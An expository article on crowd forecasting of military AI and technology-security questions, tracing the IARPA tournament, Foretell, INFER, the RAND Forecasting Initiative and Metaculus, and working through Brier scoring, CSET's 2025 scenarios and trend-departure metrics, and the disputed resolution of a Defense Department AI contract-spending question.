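# Crowd forecasting of military AI and technology-security questions: Foretell, INFER, Metaculus and what their forecasts can show

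## The platforms and how a crowd forecast is made

Crowd forecasting means asking many people how likely a future event is and combining their answers into one probability or number, the crowd forecast. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how combining answers pools what different people know and cancels out errors of judgment that point in different directions. Errors that people share cancel much less.

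Between 2020 and 2026, several websites collected crowd forecasts on military AI and technology security, including military spending on AI, export controls on chips and the adoption of AI by armed forces. Volunteers supplied most of the answers. The main project began as Foretell at Georgetown University, continued as INFER at the University of Maryland, and ended as the RAND Forecasting Initiative at RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization.

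### The IARPA tournament

Foretell and its successors owe much of their method to a competition that US intelligence agencies sponsored a decade earlier. Forecasts about world politics are usually put in words, which makes them hard to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, so an analyst who writes it can hardly be wrong. For a 2005 book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 numerical predictions from 284 experts. He found that they were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. He had promised them anonymity, so none of them could publicly win or lose.

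In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, launched the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program, or ACE, to learn how well people could forecast under better conditions. Its tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 in four seasons of about nine months each, with five research teams. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* lists George Mason University and the University of California, Berkeley, among the lead contractors. Each team recruited its own volunteers and chose how to question and train them and combine their answers. The intelligence agencies selected about 100 questions a year, the same for every team, on subjects such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe.

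*The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a case study on a US government website, describes how the program tested forecasts. Every day each team sent its current probabilities to an independent evaluator, who scored them once the outcomes were known. The teams competed with one another and with a benchmark, the plain average of a separate group of forecasters. IARPA aimed to improve on the state of the art by more than 50 percent.

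The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won clearly. Tetlock and colleagues report that in the first two years its best method beat the average of a control group of untrained volunteers working alone by 60 percent. The government case study puts the gain over the official benchmark at about 70 percent. The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different working conditions, so it could also estimate what had helped. Training against common biases improved forecasts by about 10 percent, as did working in teams or markets. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly another 10 percent of the project's lead over its rivals. The largest gain, 35 percent over plain averaging, came from giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the combined figure away from 50 percent, so that an average of 70 might become 90. This adjustment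 makes sense if people are cautious because each holds only part of the evidence, since when many of them lean the same way, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's.

Each year the project also took the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them together in teams. Some experts the project consulted expected the superforecasters' accuracy to fall back toward the average, as it would if they had been lucky, but it did not.

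The method had clear attractions for security analysts. It produced numerical forecasts, scored their accuracy and, according to the case study, could deliver a forecast within hours where traditional analysis took days or weeks. Atanasov and colleagues cite a finding that the elite teams were more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information. The volunteers were also cheap, receiving a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. Some 60 percent of them had graduate degrees, and many spent dozens of hours a week on the work, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The questions dealt with political, social and economic events, mostly no more than a year or so away, and the tournament therefore left open whether the same approach would work for the spread of a new military technology.

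### Polls and markets

Most volunteers in the Good Judgment Project answered a prediction poll, in which each person states a probability directly and the organizers combine the probabilities with a formula. If one person says 40 percent and another says 10 percent, a simple average gives 25 percent.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts instead. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. When the contract sells for $0.30, the market's estimate is roughly 30 percent. A trader who believes the true figure is 40 percent expects to gain ten cents on each contract, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. The price settles when traders no longer expect to profit from buying or selling. Markets can also use points instead of real money. From 2010 the intelligence agencies ran a market of this kind, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, on their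 classified network, using points to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that it drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ran out in 2020.

The government case study favors polls over markets, provided that the organizers use the advanced formulas from ACE, and Samotin and colleagues likewise report that the ACE polls beat the classified market. A later analysis by Atanasov and colleagues compared two market designs in an experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. In one common design, a buyer has to find a seller, so the price may not change for days when there are few traders. In the other, an automated market maker always quotes a price, so even a lone trader can move it. The automated design was more accurate, especially where few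 people traded, and it was statistically tied with team polls. Who took part mattered far more, since small groups of proven forecasters beat crowds about three times their size under either system.

Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative were all polls. If accuracy does not settle the choice between a poll and a market, convenience and explanation might. Forecasters in a poll only have to enter a number, and the site can also require them to give written reasons, which a market price does not include. For an analyst who has to defend a judgment to a superior, those reasons may be as useful as the number.

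### The life of a question

All three ran on forecasting software from the company Cultivate Labs. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) mentions that Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, does too. Good Judgment Open's published rules are detailed and a good guide to how the others worked, although the sites differed on some points.

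At RAND, researchers and the policymakers they worked for brought a broad issue to the forecasting team, which broke it down into narrower questions with definite answers. Each question had to specify what would count as a yes, by what date and according to which source. Metaculus, another large forecasting site, compares these rules to a legal contract and says two careful readers should understand a question the same way. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?", and it suggests asking instead for the country's score in a named annual report on freedom. That question has a clear answer but covers much less. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2024) defends leaving some questions a little loose, including those about military operations, because a very narrow wording can miss the event that everybody had in mind.

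One of that site's own examples is whether North Korea will conduct a missile test before 1 January 2025. Only tests after the question's opening date count. Forecasters enter a probability between 0 and 100 percent and, on the RAND site, a short rationale with sources. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) asked forecasters to return several times a month and revise their forecasts. If someone forecast twice in a day, only the last entry counted. RAND allowed AI tools for research but barred chatbot-written rationales, because government readers received reports that drew on the rationales.

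Forecasters arrive at their numbers in different ways. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, two staff members, Joseph Matveyenko and Chris Adams, describe their habits. Both start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, and adjust it for present circumstances. Matveyenko adjusts in steps, so if news seems to justify going from 20 to 80 percent, he may at first go only a third of the way. Adams once misread how a question about the Space Force budget defined its measure, and he corrected his forecast after reading other people's comments, which a simple poll would not have shown him.

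The site meanwhile combines the current forecasts. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), the site used the mean of all individual forecasts and planned to give more weight later to people with good records. RAND described the same rule and plan two years later. Good Judgment Open displays the mean of the most recent 40 percent of forecasts, and Metaculus uses a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. The choice of rule can change the crowd forecast. If five people forecast 10, 10, 20, 30 and 80 percent, the median is 20 percent, but the one forecast of 80 percent raises the mean to 30 percent.

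Good Judgment Open closes a question as of the date of the event, even if the first reports come later. If the missile test takes place on 10 November and is first reported on the 12th, the site closes the question retroactively as of the 10th and counts forecasts only through the 9th, so raising a forecast to 100 percent on the 11th doesn't improve a forecaster's score. If no test takes place, the question stays open until the deadline.

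Resolution is the decision, under the published rules, on which answer proved correct. Often an administrator only has to look up a figure in the named source. By default, Good Judgment Open uses the figure as first released and ignores later revisions. Sources can be wrong. A UN food agency once overstated figures for Pakistan by a factor of a thousand, and corrected them after Good Judgment Open's staff wrote to it. If a question cannot be settled, the organizers may void it, which means withdrawing it without scoring anybody. Metaculus separates two such situations. It marks a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. INFER and RAND both reserved the decision in disputed cases to their own teams.

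Scoring comes last. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, and lower is better. Good Judgment Open computes it over all possible answers. For a forecast of 70 percent yes, and so 30 percent no, on an event that did happen, the score is

(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.98. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5. Many authors count only the yes side, which halves every figure for a yes/no question and gives a scale from 0 to 1, so readers need to know which scale a Brier score uses. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* and the trading company Kalshi both use the 0 to 1 scale.

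The Brier score squares the difference so that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. A more obvious rule, which awards people the probability they gave to the correct answer, rewards exaggeration, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses it as its example of a bad rule. Under that rule, someone who believes in a 70 percent chance can expect 0.58 points for saying 70 and 0.70 points for saying 100. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she can expect 0.42 for saying 70, 0.50 for saying 50 and 0.60 for saying 100.

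Good Judgment Open calculates the score for each day and averages the days, carrying each forecast forward until the forecaster changes it. Someone who forecast 70 percent for the first half of a question's life and 90 percent for the second half would average 0.10 if the event happened. Because of this averaging, nearly everyone scores well on a question whose answer became obvious long before it closed. The sites therefore ranked people by relative scores, which compare them with others on the same questions.

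### From Foretell to the RAND archive

Foretell opened on 8 June 2020, the year the classified market lost its funding. It was hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research center that studies technology and security policy. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) presents the site as a pilot project built around one large question, what the technology-security landscape would look like in 2025. The pandemic had made the near future unusually uncertain, and experts were publishing striking and contradictory predictions about it. CSET proposed to link such predictions to measurable events 3 to 18 months away and ask the crowd to forecast those events.

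In January 2022 Foretell became part of a larger program, INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). Adam Russell, chief scientist of the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland, announced the change to forecasters in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (2022). More than 2,000 people had forecast on Foretell by then. ARLIS, one of 14 university research centers affiliated with the US Defense Department, ran INFER with Cultivate Labs. Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, funded the program. In September 2021 it had recommended a grant of about $8 million over two years to develop two forecasting platforms (Open Philanthropy, *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security*).

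The move changed who asked the questions. At Foretell, the scenarios came from subject experts, who were CSET analysts or outside contributors. Russell wrote that US government policymakers would define INFER's questions, at first on competitiveness in AI, advanced computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change. The plan also included separate sites for people inside the government, in addition to the public one, and RAND (2024) later described classified sites as a future goal.

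RAND took over INFER in 2024. It formed a partnership with Cultivate Labs in February and at first led INFER under its existing name. The RAND Forecasting Initiative launched under its own name in September. RAND (2024) reported 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions for that year, with participants from 66 countries. Most participants were unpaid apart from occasional prizes, but 50 pro forecasters, chosen for their accuracy, received a monthly stipend. In May 2025, RAND (2025) still spoke of becoming the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions.

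By August 2026 the platform had shut down, and its website had become a read-only archive. RAND reports 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 183,752 written rationales over seven seasons, or about 59 forecasts per person and more than nine rationales for every ten forecasts. The program published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. The 111 unscored questions would include any that were voided or still open at the end. For the scored questions, the archive preserves the resolutions, the crowd forecasts over time and the accuracy rankings. RAND does not list the rationales among the preserved material, so readers will have a harder time finding out why forecasters made the predictions they did.

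### The other platforms

Metaculus is the largest source of comparable questions outside this line. Founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, it covers science, technology and AI as well as geopolitics. It is a poll in which people can forecast yes-or-no outcomes, or forecast a date or quantity by drawing a probability distribution. Some of its questions run for decades, compared with Foretell's 18 months. Metaculus also worked with the RAND Forecasting Initiative on a student contest with 21 policy questions and on *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper about scenario planning by Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman. The platform is still running, and Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares Metaculus probabilities from 11 August 2026 with those of experts and AI systems.

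Good Judgment Open belongs to Good Judgment Inc, the company that came out of the tournament's winning team. The site groups its questions into themed contests called challenges. The company treats it as a training ground for forecasters rather than a research project. Anyone could join as of June 2024, when the company last revised the site's rules.

The British government opened its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020 to civil servants, diplomats, police officers and intelligence staff. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries after the first year, though only about 200 took part regularly in any month. They could use only public information. By February 2023 the platform had 2,000 forecasters, and INFER (2023) announced that both programs would ask their separate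 crowds the same questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet. The joint question set closed on 1 January 2024. It is not clear from the public record whether Cosmic Bazaar is still running.

Real-money markets make up the rest of the field. Durland names two that were active at the time, the Iowa Electronic Markets and Kalshi, in *Modernizing Defense Through Crowdsourcing*, an article for defense readers. The Iowa Electronic Markets are among the oldest and have a good record on elections. Kalshi lets people trade on a much wider range of events, from recessions to basketball championships.

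## Breaking a large security question into measurable ones

A policymaker who asks about a North Korean missile test usually wants to know something larger, such as whether North Korea is becoming more dangerous. The first question has a clear answer, but an administrator can't look up the answer to the second. In *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) wrote that making a question specific enough for a clear resolution rules out asking the "big" ones. CSET researchers Page, Aiken and Murdick, who later quoted them on this, proposed a way around the problem in *Future Indices* (2020) and tried it on Foretell.

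In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a recorded seminar, Tetlock (2015) described a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policymakers care about the stability of the eurozone, while forecasters in a tournament can predict Spanish bond yields. Anyone can then object that bond yields reveal little about the eurozone. Tetlock said critics might think of the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

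His remedy was to ask a cluster of small questions that bear on the large one. To judge whether China was growing more aggressive, a tournament could ask about interference with US Navy ships, clashes with Japan over disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, drone sales and defense spending. Ideally, rival experts would nominate the questions and say how far the answers would change their minds. The organizers could then ask how likely each outcome would be if each side were right. Suppose a clash with Japan has a 60 percent chance if the hawks are right about China and a 30 percent chance if the doves are. If the clash happens, the odds that the hawks are right should double.

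The political scientist Margaret Levi, who was present, doubted this reasoning from small events, because China might have a separate, local reason for each of them and still not act more aggressively on a large matter. Tetlock conceded that the events did not necessarily mean China would do so. He claimed only that they would shift the debate one way or the other.

By October 2020, he and J. Peter Scoblic had written a *Foreign Affairs* article that combined such clusters with scenario planning, in which organizations imagine several futures and prepare for them. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes their view that scenarios are often "too panoramic" to be useful, while forecasts are too narrow. A cluster of forecasts could give early signs of which scenario was coming. For example, if forecasters doubted that an effective COVID-19 vaccine would be available by the following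 spring, a government would do well to plan for a long pandemic.

### The scenarios for 2025

Foretell used a simplified version of this idea. Four days after the site opened in June 2020, *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) described three ways the next five years might go. It based them on two uncertainties: whether US-China tensions would rise or fall, and whether the AI industry would prosper or decline.

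In the first scenario, Domestic & Securitized, tensions rise and the AI industry declines. The global economy gets worse through 2021 and does not recover. The two countries clash in the South China Sea and almost completely separate their economies. Defense money replaces private funding for speculative AI projects, and research becomes less open.

Virtually Integrated is the hopeful scenario. The economy rebounds, and tensions with China ease because of shared interests in trade and stability. Technology companies that began hiring remote workers during the pandemic keep doing so and build global workforces. The pandemic has also made people familiar with automation, so demand and private investment grow quickly.

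In Tense Economic-Security Balance, the AI industry booms despite rising tensions. Companies want foreign talent and free trade, while the government wants to protect research and supply chains. The technology sector grows bold enough to resist security restrictions, and the conflict between economic and security interests becomes the main issue in American politics.

In the fourth combination, both tensions and the AI industry decline. Aiken and Page left it out because its most likely cause was an "AI winter", a slump in the field that would make AI matter less to security anyway. Page and colleagues later said instead that the experts they consulted thought it unlikely. Without this combination, no result could suggest that AI would matter less than CSET expected.

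The scenarios called for different policies. Export controls, for example, would have a different role if the AI industry operated as one global network. A government can choose policies that do tolerably well in every scenario, but such hedging is expensive, and the government needs less of it as one scenario becomes more probable.

### From a scenario to a trend departure

The scenarios lay too far ahead for CSET to put them to the crowd directly, so the researchers first broke each one into predictors, trends that should appear beforehand, such as "increasing U.S.-China tensions". Because nobody can measure "tensions" directly, they then chose metrics for each predictor that could be measured within the next 3 to 18 months. CSET recognized at the launch that no single metric would fully capture a predictor and wanted several for each.

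For US-China tensions, Page and colleagues used four:

- total trade in goods between the two countries
- the share of O visas, which the United States gives to people of extraordinary ability, that went to Chinese nationals
- the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China in an annual Pew survey
- Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace, measured by how often Japan sent up aircraft in response

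Forecasters saw the past values of each metric and predicted the next ones. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters at the time, most of them graduate students, but far fewer answered any one question. The question on US-China trade in 2021 opened on 28 September 2020, only a few weeks before the brief appeared. It had attracted 69 forecasters when it closed in March 2021, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020).

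CSET also made a second forecast without the crowd. It used exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method that extends past values into the future and gives recent ones more weight. The method produces a projection and a 95 percent confidence interval around it, which is the range where the next value should fall 19 times out of 20 if the old pattern continues. The trend departure measures how far some other value lies from the projection:

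trend departure = (value − projection) ÷ width of the 95 percent confidence interval

The value can be the crowd forecast or the actual result once it is known. CSET later published the full calculation for US-China trade in 2020. The projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd predicted $510 billion, and actual trade was $560 billion.

Forecast departure: (510 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.8

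Actual departure: (560 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.5

The crowd correctly expected trade to fall below its trend but overestimated the shortfall. Its error was 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the projection. If the $151 billion is the full width of the interval, actual trade was almost exactly at its lower end. CSET counted anything under 0.3 as no departure, 0.3 to 1 as moderate and more than 1 as large, and acknowledged that these cutoffs were arbitrary.

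Dividing by the width of the interval puts steady and erratic series on a common scale, since a small change in a steady series can be as surprising as a large change in an erratic one. But one shock can widen the interval used to measure the next, so a second shock can produce a smaller departure even if it is larger in dollars. In 2019, US-China trade was $109 billion below its projection and the interval was $71 billion wide, so the departure was 1.5. For 2021, the crowd expected a larger gap of $142 billion, but the unusual 2019 figure had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9. This is reasonable for a measure of surprise, which is how Page and colleagues described it, but awkward for a measure of tension, since a second bad year presumably makes relations worse.

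### Adding up the metrics

The last step was to combine the metrics. Page and colleagues counted a fall in trade or in visas as positive here, because either would be a sign of rising tension. The crowd's forecasts gave departures of 0.9 for trade, 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for Japanese airspace. The simple average is

(0.9 + 1.1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.6.

An analyst who thought trade especially important and the airspace incursions unimportant could weight them at 50 and 10 percent, and the other two at 20 percent each:

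(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1.1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.8.

Page and colleagues did the same for four other predictors, using simple averages. The last three columns show which direction of change would fit each scenario.

| Predictor | Departure of each metric | Average | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | Lower trade 0.9; fewer O visas 1.1; unfavorable opinion 0.5; airspace incursions 0 | 0.6 | Up | Down | Up |
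| Defense Department investment in AI research | Contracts 0.4; grants 0 | 0.2 | Up | Down | Up |
| Commercial investment in AI research | Big technology companies' revenue 0.3; private fundraising 0.3; machine learning job postings 0 | 0.2 | Down | Up | Up |
| Skilled migration | H-1B work visas at big technology companies −0.3 | −0.3 | Down | Up | Not used |
| Remote technology work | Remote software engineering jobs 5.2 | 5.2 | Flat or down | Up | Not used |

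Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely, and that they were close in likelihood. The crowd expected more tension and more defense investment than past trends implied, which was evidence against the Virtually Integrated scenario. Evidence on commercial investment mildly favored Tense Economic-Security Balance. Page and colleagues hoped that questions then in preparation, on globalization and on relations between the Defense Department and the technology industry, would show which of the two leading scenarios was more likely. CSET later devoted a separate study to the second subject.

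They did not calculate a score for each scenario because, they wrote, with so few metrics another round of averaging would magnify errors without adding insight. Foretell therefore never produced a probability for any of the three scenarios. This was also its biggest difference from Tetlock's proposal, which weights each outcome by how much likelier it is under one view than under the other. Nobody at Foretell estimated how much likelier a fall in trade would be in one scenario than in another. Trade was expected to move in the same direction in both leading scenarios, so even a perfect trade forecast could hardly help to choose between them.

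### How much the choice of metrics decides

The largest number in the table, a departure of 5.2 for remote software jobs, had no visible effect on the conclusion. Those jobs were the only metric for their predictor, so the predictor also scored 5.2. If Page and colleagues had averaged the predictors for each scenario, counting a departure as positive where it fitted the scenario and negative where it did not, Virtually Integrated would have come first with about 0.9. Tense Economic-Security Balance would have scored 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized −0.9. Without the remote jobs metric, Virtually Integrated would have come last, at −0.2. Page and colleagues were sensible not to average the predictors, because one metric could have decided which scenario came first.

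The 5.2 figure was also doubtful. It came from a question about the first quarter of 2021, which Foretell later voided because of an error in the historical data, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of software engineer job postings between July 1 and September* (2021). The projection depends on the historical data, so the error may well have distorted the figure. When CSET compared 16 crowd forecasts with their outcomes, it reported a forecast departure of 1.7 for remote jobs and an actual departure of 1.6. Using 1.7 in the averages above would put Tense Economic-Security Balance back in first place.

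The crowd was right that remote work would grow far faster than its past trend. The growth lasted and extended well beyond software. *Remote work across jobs, companies, and space*, a study of more than 250 million job postings, found that the share of US postings offering remote work at least one day a week more than tripled between 2019 and early 2023. CSET's *Tech Jobs are Going Remote; UK Leads the Way* explains that CSET tracked the metric because remote work would make location matter less to whom companies could hire. But the accurate forecast was weak evidence for the scenario it was supposed to support, because an American company can let its staff work from home without hiring anyone abroad, and growth in remote work is little evidence about relations with China.

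Levi's objection also applies to the tensions predictor. A pandemic can reduce both trade and visas without any new quarrel between governments. The four metrics also differed so much that the choice of which to include mattered more than their weights. With the same forecasts, using only trade and visas would have given an average of 1.0, while using only public opinion and airspace incursions would have given about 0.25.

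Some of the most distinctive parts of the scenarios had no metrics. In Tense Economic-Security Balance, Aiken and Page expected growing public interest in automation and growing disputes over open research, skilled migration and supply chains. Next to each of these predictors they wrote "Seeking suggestions". Which parts of the scenarios the crowd could forecast therefore depended partly on the available data. It can also be hard to know what to track. Axios gives the example of the original 2012 paper on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which journalists ignored when it appeared but which led to a Nobel Prize eight years later.

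Page and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They had made many technical choices, including the projection method and how to put different metrics on one scale, and they published their data and model so that others could improve on them. But they argued that many such choices hardly affected the results, because they were looking only for big changes, which should show up under any reasonable method.

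This is a fair answer about weights, since 0.6 and 0.8 both indicate a moderate rise in tensions. It is a weaker defense of the brief's own conclusion, which relied partly on two averages of 0.2, too small to count as a departure by the standard CSET later used. Small differences could even change direction between versions of CSET's later accuracy test. In one version, CSET put actual Defense Department spending on AI contracts 0.4 above the projection, but in another it put spending on both contracts and grants below it. The reply also does not address the choice of metrics, which Page and colleagues did list among the sources of error. That choice is the harder problem, because a better statistical method cannot make remote jobs a good measure of global integration.

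Page and colleagues also suggested more modest uses. Two analysts who disagree about where the country is heading might agree on which figures would show who was right. And if officials had already decided how to respond to a scenario such as Domestic & Securitized, they could use dozens of regularly updated metrics to tell whether it was approaching. A rough index may be enough for either purpose, as long as people do not mistake it for a probability. The forecasters would also have to be honest. Page and colleagues acknowledged that people could try to manipulate the results to promote a policy, but judged the risk too small to outweigh the benefits.

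### The scenarios against events

A single metric can be misleading, and anyone judging tensions between the United States and China by trade alone would have thought they were easing in 2022. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that trade in goods between the two countries reached a record $690.6 billion that year, even as their governments grew further apart on economic and political issues.

Trade then fell steeply in 2025, when the United States exported $106.3 billion in goods to China and imported $308.4 billion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (2026). The total of $414.7 billion was about 29 percent lower than in 2024 and 40 percent below the 2022 record. Imports from China of advanced technology products, the goods closest to Foretell's subject, fell even more sharply, from $112.3 billion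 in 2024 to $61.7 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, Annual Revision* (2026).

This fits the two scenarios with rising tensions better than Virtually Integrated, but it falls well short of the almost complete separation in Domestic & Securitized. Supply chains also become less international in that scenario, whereas in 2025 the United States bought less from China and more from elsewhere. Its total goods imports rose by $143.2 billion, and its imports of advanced technology products from Taiwan roughly doubled, to $163 billion.

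The AI industry's fortunes are easier to judge. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI also notes that OpenAI, SoftBank and other companies announced Stargate that year, a plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centers by 2029. By contrast, Domestic & Securitized had described an industry short of private money and increasingly reliant on the military.

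The evidence on defense spending is more limited. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, but this total covers all agencies and stops before 2025, so it doesn't show whether defense investment rose as the two high-tension scenarios required. Dependence on government money still looks very unlikely, since private investors spent about 14 times that total in 2025 alone.

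Tense Economic-Security Balance therefore came closest on both of Aiken and Page's starting uncertainties. Foretell deserves only a little credit for this, because its brief named two of three scenarios as the most likely, and a random choice of two would have included the right one two times out of three. Page and colleagues cited only the small departure in commercial investment to favor Tense Economic-Security Balance over Domestic & Securitized, and that departure came from forecasts about 2020 and 2021, years before the investment boom of 2025. The much larger departure in remote work also counted against Domestic & Securitized, but it came from the question that Foretell later voided. None of the metrics on Aiken and Page's list measured what AI systems could do. A forecaster who expected much more capable systems by 2025 could forecast job postings or company revenue, but had no question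 about the systems' capabilities.

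## Questions about military AI spending

Foretell used two questions, one on research contracts and one on research grants, as its only metrics for Defense Department investment in AI. Both proved hard to resolve, and Foretell had to void the follow-up to each, even though spending seems easier to measure than tension between governments or the abilities of AI systems. The US government publishes records of its contracts, so an administrator should be able to resolve a spending question by looking up a total.

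### What counted as an AI research contract

In August 2020 Foretell asked how much the Defense Department would spend on AI research contracts between 1 July and 31 December 2020. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020) explains why no official figure gives this amount. The department's budget documents separate research from procurement (buying systems) but combine research contracts with research grants. Records of actual spending, mainly from the Federal Procurement Data System, separate contracts from grants but not research from procurement.

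Foretell turned to Bloomberg Government, a commercial data service that combines the procurement records with other sources and sorts contract transactions into markets. A transaction counted only if Bloomberg Government placed it in its "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" market and it carried a "Research and Development" product service code, the government's label for what a contract buys. A contract to develop new image recognition software could count, but an order for finished software would not. The question also used calendar years, while the federal fiscal year begins in October, so the six months fell across two budgets and forecasters could not check the total against either one.

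When the question closed on 7 December, the crowd forecast was a 3 percent chance of less than $200 million, 7 percent for $200-300 million, 22 percent for $300-400 million, 35 percent for $400-500 million and 33 percent for more than $500 million. The 83 participants had made only 109 forecasts, so at least 57 of them never revised their first answer.

By then most of the six months had passed, which could have made the question easier. CSET Foretell later acknowledged that forecasters on some questions might have used data from the period they were forecasting. It checked the questions where this risk seemed high and found that earlier forecasts gave much the same results, but it still decided to close future questions before the forecast period began.

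### Two results for one question

The first result suggested that the crowd's forecast was much too high. Early in 2021, in the background to a follow-up question about the second half of that year, CSET Foretell gave the correct answer as $302.8 million, compared with a mean forecast of $441 million, and called this "the crowd's biggest miss to date." Spending in the first half of 2020 had been $490.5 million, so the crowd had expected a fall of about 10 percent, while the actual fall appeared to be 38 percent. The $302.8 million figure was public by 16 February 2021, when *Added smarkets* (NunoSempere, 2021), an update to a public collection of forecasting questions, included the same background text.

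On 26 April, however, Foretell resolved the original question in the $400-500 million band, which the crowd had thought most likely and which contained its mean forecast of $441 million. The forecast was therefore off by at most $59 million, down from the earlier miss of $138 million. CSET later put the actual trend departure for contracts at 0.4 and the crowd's at 0.5, which suggests that the final total was a little below the mean forecast.

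The archive contains no reason for the change, but the most likely explanation is a reporting delay. The archived version of the follow-up, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2021), no longer includes the remark about the biggest miss. In its place is a new sentence stating that procurement data may be delayed by up to 90 days and that the question will be resolved with the data available on 1 April 2022, by which time even a contract signed on 31 December should have appeared.

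The dates for the original question fit this explanation. In mid-January 2021, when the follow-up opened, a full 90-day delay would have hidden every contract signed after mid-October, or about two-fifths of the six months. By 26 April the delay had passed. This explanation is an inference from the dates and the new wording. Bloomberg Government might also have reclassified some contracts, and according to the follow-up, updates from the data vendor can change past values.

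The early figure may have misled people who answered the follow-up. They saw $302.8 million as the most recent result, but the final total was at least $97 million higher. By the time 85 people had forecast, the crowd gave a 27 percent chance that spending would be $350 million or less.

Good Judgment Open's rule of using the first published figure would have made the low total final. The rule works well for figures such as the monthly unemployment rate, which a statistical agency publishes on a known date. A procurement database has no such first release, because records arrive continuously and the total depends on the day someone checks. Naming that day in advance, as Foretell did in the follow-up, solves most of the problem.

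### Scoring the bands

The two results also lead to different judgments of the same forecast. If spending was $302.8 million, the final crowd forecast has a Brier score, added up over all five bands, of

0.03² + 0.07² + (1 − 0.22)² + 0.35² + 0.33² = 0.85.

If it was between $400 million and $500 million, the score is

0.03² + 0.07² + 0.22² + (1 − 0.35)² + 0.33² = 0.59.

Someone who knew nothing and gave each band 20 percent would score 0.80 under either result. The crowd did slightly worse than that under the first result and clearly better under the second.

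This version of the score ignores the order of the bands. A forecaster who puts 90 percent on the band next to the correct one scores no better than someone who puts 90 percent on the band farthest away. Good Judgment Open therefore uses an "ordered categorical scoring rule" for such questions, which gives some credit for near misses. *Ordinal brier scoring* (swiftsam, 2014), a short program based on a definition in the ACE tournament's testing plan, shows how a rule of this kind works. It splits the bands at each boundary to make yes-or-no questions, in this case whether spending exceeded $200 million, $300 million, $400 million and $500 million, and averages their Brier scores.

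| Result | Crowd, plain score | Equal odds, plain score | Crowd, ordered score | Equal odds, ordered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $302.8 million | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| $400-500 million | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

It is unclear which rule Foretell applied. The 2022 INFER rules that RAND preserved mention the Brier score but no special treatment of ordered answers. The choice does not affect the comparison here, since under both rules the crowd scores worse than equal odds on the first result and better on the second.

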